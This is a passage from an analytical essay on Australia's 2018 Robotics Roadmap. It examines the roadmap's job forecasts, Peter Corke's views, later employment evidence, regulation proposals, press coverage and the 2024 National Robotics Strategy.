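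Australia also had evidence on how well such transitions work. Chapter 3 notes that tariff cuts had transformed textiles, steel, shipbuilding and car making over the previous 30 years, and argues that good planning can minimise the harm to workers. But it doesn't say what happened to the workers in those industries. Their experience was probably the most relevant evidence available, and a few figures on how many found new jobs, and at what pay, would have been more useful than the Oxford forecasts.

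Job totals also don't measure whether the new work is good. Synergies quotes Robert Hillard, a managing partner at Deloitte, who divides future workers into those who work *for* machines, such as warehouse pickers following a computer's instructions, those who work *with* them, such as surgeons, and those who work *on* them, such as programmers. A teller who becomes a picker would count as a success in the totals because they have found new work.

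### Corke's own view

Five months before the roadmap came out, Peter Corke said in Times Higher Education's *Interview with Peter Corke* (2018) that the biggest misconception about his field was that "robots are going to take your job". He explained that roboticists at the time were "happy if our robots do something useful for a few hours". But he also said that robotics could replace a lot of physical labour, and "perhaps in time all physical labour". He asked what people would do then, how they would get what they need without jobs, whether to ban the technology and whether a universal basic wage was the answer, but he left these questions open.

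He had also sounded uneasy the year before, on ABC radio in Brisbane. He welcomed robots that would do dangerous and unpleasant work in mining and farming. A listener asked whether the social contract was being broken. According to a blog post by the State Library of Queensland (2017), Corke admitted that he shared the concern that robots could damage people's sense of purpose and meaning by replacing them at work. This is the library's paraphrase and may be stronger than what he said.

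Corke's reassurance and his worry are consistent, because the first is about the robots of 2018 and the second is about much better ones. He saw little threat in the short term and possibly a very large one later. Oddly, this reverses the order in the roadmap, where Keay's team expected short-term trouble followed by long-term prosperity.

The roadmap and Corke differ partly because they cover different technologies. "Robotics" in the roadmap includes office software, which was already replacing bank staff, while Corke was talking about physical machines that still broke down. But they also disagree about the distant future, or at least Corke considered a case that chapter 3 barely discusses. The income effect creates jobs only if people can still do some things better or more cheaply than machines. If robots did all physical work, the builders and restaurants in the warehouse example would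 spend their extra revenue on robots too.

In 2018, non-physical work seemed the obvious refuge from automation, and Corke called people in prosperous countries lucky to have that option. By 2025 he was less sure what to expect. In Control Design's *2025 robotics honoree shares insights on education, AI and the future*, he was unenthusiastic about humanoid robots in factories, where existing robot arms are faster, stronger and more accurate, and compared the rush of investment with the early days of self-driving cars. AI impressed him far more. He said coding assistants were transforming how people create software, and wondered whether engineering design would come to be seen as less important, as arithmetic and spelling have been in schools. He said of the late 2030s, when today's ten-year-olds will finish university, "Frankly, I don't know what that world will look like."

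He also said he would once have recommended science and engineering as a path to a wide range of jobs in those fields. He now values robotics lessons mainly because they motivate students to learn. The roadmap, by contrast, presents technical education as preparation for "the jobs of the future".

Corke has since discussed the economic implications of automation on the podcast Untangling Web3. According to a notice from the Australian Cobotics Centre (2025), he also gave an interview about Australian robotics on ABC Radio National on 25 November 2025. The published notes for these appearances contain no forecast about jobs.

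### Jobs since the roadmap

Economists have since found that industrial robots affected employment differently in different countries. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American regions between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment in Germany between 1994 and 2014. German factories lost jobs, but business services gained enough to offset the losses.

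So the substitution effect outweighed the income effect in the United States, while in Germany the two roughly cancelled out. The numbers are small, though. Australia had 0.6 robots per thousand workers in 2015, according to Synergies Economic Consulting, compared with an average of 1.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If the American estimate held in Australia, catching up with that average would eliminate around 40,000 jobs.

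About 12.6 million Australians had jobs when the roadmap came out and about 14.6 million did in 2025, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, and unemployment was lower, at a little over 4 per cent. The income effect that Keay's team described can't explain this growth, because it depends on rising productivity, and productivity barely rose. Employment grew along with the population. Australia had neither the mass unemployment that people feared nor the automation boom that was supposed to create the new jobs.

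AI is a more serious test, because it undermines the A$2.2 trillion estimate's division between tasks that can be automated and tasks that are hard to automate. AlphaBeta's examples of hard-to-automate work include an analyst writing a commentary on an industry trend. Its automatable examples include fruit picking, car repairs and surgery. That ranking now looks nearly reversed, because AI systems write commentaries and computer programs, but robots that can repair an unfamiliar car are still at the research stage.

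Early studies disagree about how AI has affected jobs. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Both studies predate the much stronger AI systems of 2026.

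Similarly, the German robot study found that factory workers mostly stayed with their employer, often in a different role, and that the lost jobs were ones young people would otherwise have entered. If AI follows this pattern in Australia, the roadmap's retraining schemes would be aimed at the wrong people. They are meant especially for those already in the workforce, but the people who lose out would be those looking for a first job, such as new graduates.

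## Regulation, press reception and government response

Retraining was only part of what Keay's team wanted from government. They also wanted new rules for robots, and relief from some of the old ones. The recommendations in the roadmap include five requests of this kind:

- Ethical, legal and regulatory frameworks for robots, in line with models emerging abroad, such as the European Union's.
- A government body to speed up approval of new technology for commercial use, working with other agencies, industry and unions.
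- Test beds where developers could proceed by trial and error, "free from regulatory constraints", with driverless vehicles and remote medicine as the examples.
- Safety and operating standards that match international ones.
- A national robotics strategy, partly to share knowledge and skills.

### Too many rules and too few

The people Keay's team interviewed, most of them from business, said existing laws were holding the industry back. The roadmap's example is a surveying company that wants to monitor a site by drone but faces airspace regulations written for other purposes. The section on law doesn't give approval times or the number of products the rules had kept off the market, so it is hard to tell how large the barrier was.

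Australia had too few rules for robots in homes. Its well-established safety standards were for industrial robots, which traditionally work in locked cells away from people. A robot vacuum cleaner or personal-care robot shares a room with its owner, often outside the workplaces that the standards were written for. An international safety standard for personal-care robots existed, but Keay's team said only that Australia might adopt it in future.

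Responsibility for robot safety was also unclear. Most robots in Australia come from abroad, and the roadmap lists the parties who might be responsible: the manufacturer if it is Australian, the importer, the supplier, the integrator (the firm that fits the robot into a customer's operations), the designer, the retailer and, in a workplace, the employer. It says that all of them "bear equal responsibility". If a care robot drops a patient, this gives the patient and the parties' insurers little help in settling who is liable.

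Keay's team were more candid about robotic vision, the Centre's own field. They write that nobody had settled when a vision system counts as safe. They ask whether it must recognise every person in any weather and light, and how much backup it needs in case a part fails. These are good questions, and they cast some doubt on the claim, a few paragraphs earlier, that robots should be safer than people because they are engineered.

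Workshop participants wanted ethics addressed at once. They asked whether a robot on a fully automated farm should be allowed to kill livestock, whether a robot should massage someone in aged care, and who is responsible when a driverless car kills somebody. The roadmap calls for national guidelines or a charter, and cites a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robot law and South Korea's plans for an ethics charter. It also states that Korean law gives robots rights, including the right "to exist without fear of injury or death". This appears to be wrong. South Korea has a law to promote its robot industry and has worked on ethics charters, but it gives machines no legal rights.

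### Faster approval and more safeguards

Keay's team wanted robots approved faster and regulated more thoroughly, and had mixed views of Australia's existing regulators. At a workshop, the roadmap's co-chairs listed the country's regulatory regimes among the industry's strengths and the lack of a plan for regulating robots among its weaknesses. A case study about a drone competition praises the practical approach of the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, which regulates drones, and whose approach had encouraged Google to test deliveries in Australia. But an example about surveying presents its airspace rules as an obstacle.

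The co-chairs also counted "regulatory arbitrage" as a strength. The term usually means moving an activity to where the rules are loosest. Their example was a zone where drones could fly beyond the operator's line of sight. A country can attract developers that way, but the approach fits oddly with the same document's ambition to lead the world in ethical and legal frameworks.

Speed and safety don't always conflict. The 2022 edition, which Keay produced for a new industry association, gives an example from Australia's maritime rules, which assume that a vessel has a crew. An uncrewed boat generally can't meet the design and equipment requirements, so its operator has to apply for an exemption, which takes up both the operator's and the regulator's time. Rules written for uncrewed boats could save time and improve safety.

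But the same chapter attributes some of the delay to applicants. Some don't understand the rules, or have no operating data to show that their robot is safe. Others rely on an AI system to control a risk and don't explain how it works. In those cases the regulator has good reason to be slow, and an office with orders to hurry would be under pressure to approve those applications anyway.

It is unclear whether the proposed body would grant approvals itself or only press other regulators for them. If it granted them, it would have a conflict of interest, because Keay's team also wanted it to "expedite and incentivise" the path to market. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly for that reason. Union involvement might have been some check on the Australian body, though the roadmap doesn't specify whether a union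 could delay an approval.

Test beds are a more promising compromise, since they limit who can get hurt. Western Australia's iron-ore mines have worked much like one. They are on private land with few bystanders, and Rio Tinto itself reported that its driverless trucks had caused no injuries since trials began in 2008, which is a strong safety record. But the mines were never free from regulation, so Australia's best precedent for a test bed is evidence against the roadmap's version. According to the 2022 edition, mining is highly regulated, and the companies approached the state regulator early to establish a code of practice that operators now use around the world.

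Remote medicine is a much worse fit because patients would be exposed to the errors, often in places with few other services. The recommendation doesn't specify who would supervise such trials or compensate anyone harmed.

Keay's team hoped to win a social licence, meaning public acceptance beyond legal permission, in two ways. One recommendation asks for research into people's social and cultural concerns. Another claims that better awareness of robots' benefits, including job creation, would itself provide the licence. This claim seems naive, because a bank teller may know that customers like the banking app and still object to losing her job to it. A campaign about job creation would also look foolish if the early job losses that chapter 3 predicts came first.

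"A Robotics Roadmap for Australia" takes public doubt more seriously in a passage on design, which says that designers, policymakers and society should decide "whether a system should be built at all" before it reaches a hospital or a courtroom. None of the 18 recommendations explains who would make that decision, or how.

### The launch and the press

Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, launched the roadmap on 18 June 2018. He said that robots had been science fiction in his childhood and were now appearing in every industry. Kim Carr, Labor's shadow innovation minister, said that media reporting had made robotics and automation "bogey words to many people", according to InnovationAus, a technology policy news site. He argued that the choice was how to introduce the machines, and that "machines don't make sweatshops, only people do". His argument places responsibility on employers,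 whereas the roadmap's awareness campaign would place it on a public that hasn't yet understood the benefits.

At least nine outlets covered the roadmap's launch, and they did not stoke fear of robots. Nearly all were trade publications, and much of what they ran was lightly edited publicity. Contact's *Australia's first Robotics Roadmap launched* (2018), a defence article, says the roadmap will strengthen national defence, while Infrastructure Magazine's *Robotics Roadmap launched* (2018) says it will help the construction industry. Both articles and Defence Connect's *Australia launches first Robotics Roadmap* call the Centre "world-leading" and credit it with a "vital national roadshow", so the Centre probably sent each trade its own version of one press release.

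Press coverage did not challenge the roadmap's A$2.2 trillion figure. Computerworld called it a dividend that automation "promises to deliver" if business fully embraces it. Keay also called it a dividend, in a quotation that appeared in both ProcessOnline's *Australian Robotics Roadmap launched* (2018) and ElectronicsOnline's *Robotics Roadmap to guide automation in Australia* (2018). She said the money would come "if we encourage businesses to accelerate their uptake". Her quotation leaves out the roadmap's other condition, that displaced workers find new jobs, which InnovationAus and the engineering magazine Create mentioned.

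InnovationAus, Computerworld, ProcessOnline and ElectronicsOnline didn't tell readers that the estimate came from AlphaBeta or that Google had commissioned it. Keay credited AlphaBeta in her Robohub article, so a reporter could have found the source in a few minutes.

Energy News Bulletin's *Energy sector primed for robotics revolution* left out the trillion-dollar figures and described what the roadmap says about oil, gas and mining, which was probably more useful to its readers. Infrastructure Magazine reported Keay's remark that vision systems could "monitor and enforce worker safety" on building sites. The magazine quoted only Keay and Finkel, though a union would surely have had questions about using cameras to enforce rules on its members.

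The outlets relied heavily on Keay and apparently never quoted Corke. Web searches turn up no ABC or national newspaper report of the launch, no union response and no published critique of the economics. Probably few people outside the industry had noticed the figures, so the lack of response doesn't show that anyone found them convincing.

### A second edition and a change of argument

Computerworld reported that the consultation had led government agencies, universities and companies to form the Sixth Wave Alliance in May 2018. A more lasting result was the Robotics Australia Group, an industry association chaired by Keay, which took over the roadmap after the Centre closed at the end of 2020. Consultations for the 2022 edition involved 1,058 people, up from 92, and took place mostly online because of the pandemic.

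In 2018 the promised trillions were to come from using robots, whoever made them, but four years later Keay wrote that the benefits of using robots were well understood, and that Australia had to make its own or remain "a nation of renters". She did not estimate what making them would be worth. She wrote that economic theory did not address the question, but that the gain was "self-evident". Economists have in fact argued since the nineteenth century about whether governments should nurture new industries, and many would say it depends on the industry.

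The later edition's investment figures were encouraging. Publicly reported venture capital for Australian robotics and drone companies had totalled A$6.5 million by 2018, and another A$130 million had followed. But Australia's use of industrial robots had fallen to 75 per 10,000 manufacturing employees, from more than 80 in the first edition, while the world average had risen from 74 to 113.

Keay also estimated the revenue of Australian robotics companies at A$18 billion, up from A$12 billion in 2018. The government later repeated both numbers as the worth of the industry, without mentioning that the 2018 figure included the companies' entire revenue.

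### The National Robotics Strategy

The national strategy took almost six years. After Labor won office in 2022, the industry minister, Ed Husic, appointed a committee to advise on it. Its members included Keay and Andrew Dettmer, national president of the Australian Manufacturing Workers' Union, according to FST Media's *Govt releases first National Robotics Strategy*.

In April 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *National Robotics Strategy Discussion Paper*. The paper acknowledges public worry about jobs but says that research points to a net gain, for which it cites an SBS news story. It also cites an OECD finding that employment grew faster in countries that invested more in robots. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since firms in a growing economy can better afford robots.

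The discussion paper handles test beds better than the 2018 roadmap did, because it suggests developing remote sites together with traditional owners and native title holders. Much of the "empty" land that makes Australia attractive for testing belongs to them, but the roadmap's recommendation doesn't mention them.

Husic released the department's *National Robotics Strategy* in May 2024. Its headline figure comes from a 2019 report by the consultancy McKinsey, which estimated that automation could add A$170 billion to A$600 billion a year to GDP by 2030. The top of the range is more than three times the bottom, so the estimate is rough at best. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, opened its coverage with the A$600 billion figure.

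The department repeated a mistake from 2018 by using McKinsey's estimate for automation in general in a strategy that covers only automation made possible by robots. The strategy's summary of the estimate also leaves out the discussion paper's condition that the gain depended on enough public and private investment.

McKinsey also expected automation to raise annual productivity growth by 50 to 150 per cent. The strategy puts Australia's growth over the previous two decades at 1.2 per cent a year. A 50 per cent increase would raise that to 1.8 per cent, the rate Keay had called inadequate in 2018.

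In his foreword, Husic adds that a 1 per cent increase in robotics can raise economy-wide productivity by 0.8 per cent. He gives no source, and the claim is not plausible if taken literally. Australia had about 7,500 industrial robots when the roadmap came out, so a 1 per cent increase would be 75 machines. In an economy of more than A$2 trillion, 0.8 per cent is at least A$16 billion a year, or over A$200 million per added robot. Perhaps the original figure referred to something else, such as a percentage-point change in another quantity.

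ATSE, the national academy of technology and engineering, welcomed the strategy in *National Robotics Strategy a strong foundation for thriving industry* (2024). Keay is a fellow of the academy. In InnovationAus's *'No reason' we can't be a top exporter*, Joseph Brookes called the plan "lightly detailed", which is fair, since it has goals and indicators of success but no numerical targets, and the department promises benchmarks only after a first review. The strategy also credits the 2018 roadmap to the Robotics Australia Group, which didn't exist at the time.

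### What government adopted and what it paid for

Several of the 18 recommendations are too broad to score. Almost any education policy would count as building "national capability through education, training and research". The more specific ones fared as follows:

| Proposal in 2018 | What followed |
|---|---|
| National strategy and industry body | Robotics Australia Group, then the 2024 strategy |
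| Regional clusters | Clusters in Queensland and Western Australia |
| Microcredentials | Ten in Queensland, through a partnership with a mining company |
| Test beds | Sites under development at Neerabup and Cloncurry, but no large shared facility by 2022 |
| Ethical framework | Voluntary principles for AI, but no robot charter |
| Body to speed approvals | Requested again in 2022 and absent from the 2024 strategy |
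| Robotics category in official statistics | Still missing in 2022 |
| Government-funded robotics contests | Requested again in 2022 |

The national strategy is the roadmap's clearest success, and the clusters and microcredentials are partial successes. Not all the training can be attributed to the roadmap, because Western Australia and Rio Tinto began developing automation courses in April 2018, two months before its launch.

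Brandon How reported in InnovationAus's *Robotics strategy delayed as discussion paper launches* in 2023 that the government had committed no extra funding to the robotics strategy. Husic pointed instead to A$1 billion for critical technologies within the National Reconstruction Fund, a A$15 billion government investment fund, and called it a "huge layer of capital". But robotics has to compete with other technologies for that money, and the department says only that the A$1 billion "may include" robotics. InnovationAus's *Building new tech industries* found nothing specifically for robotics in the federal budget from that period, despite more than 100 submissions on the strategy. The government did create a robotics and automation section within the public service.

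The 2024 strategy mostly lists programs the government was already running, and under its disclaimer it does not commit the government to any particular course of action. One program, the Industry Growth Program, gave a grant to ARM Hub, a Brisbane centre that helps manufacturers adopt robots. But by the 2026–27 budget the program had stopped taking new applications, with no new money or announced successor, according to Robotics Australia Group's *The 2026–27 Federal Budget*. The association did welcome the defence force's serious spending on autonomous systems. Keay's team had hoped for something like the American National Robotics Initiative, but Australia has not created one.

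Regulation has moved slowly too. In 2024 the department still described the rules for driverless vehicles on public roads as work in progress. The strategy left most questions about AI to a separate government program, which in September 2024 proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped that approach and relied mainly on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise on risks. A company with a new kind of robot would still have to work out which aviation, transport, workplace, consumer product and privacy rules apply to it, much as in 2018.
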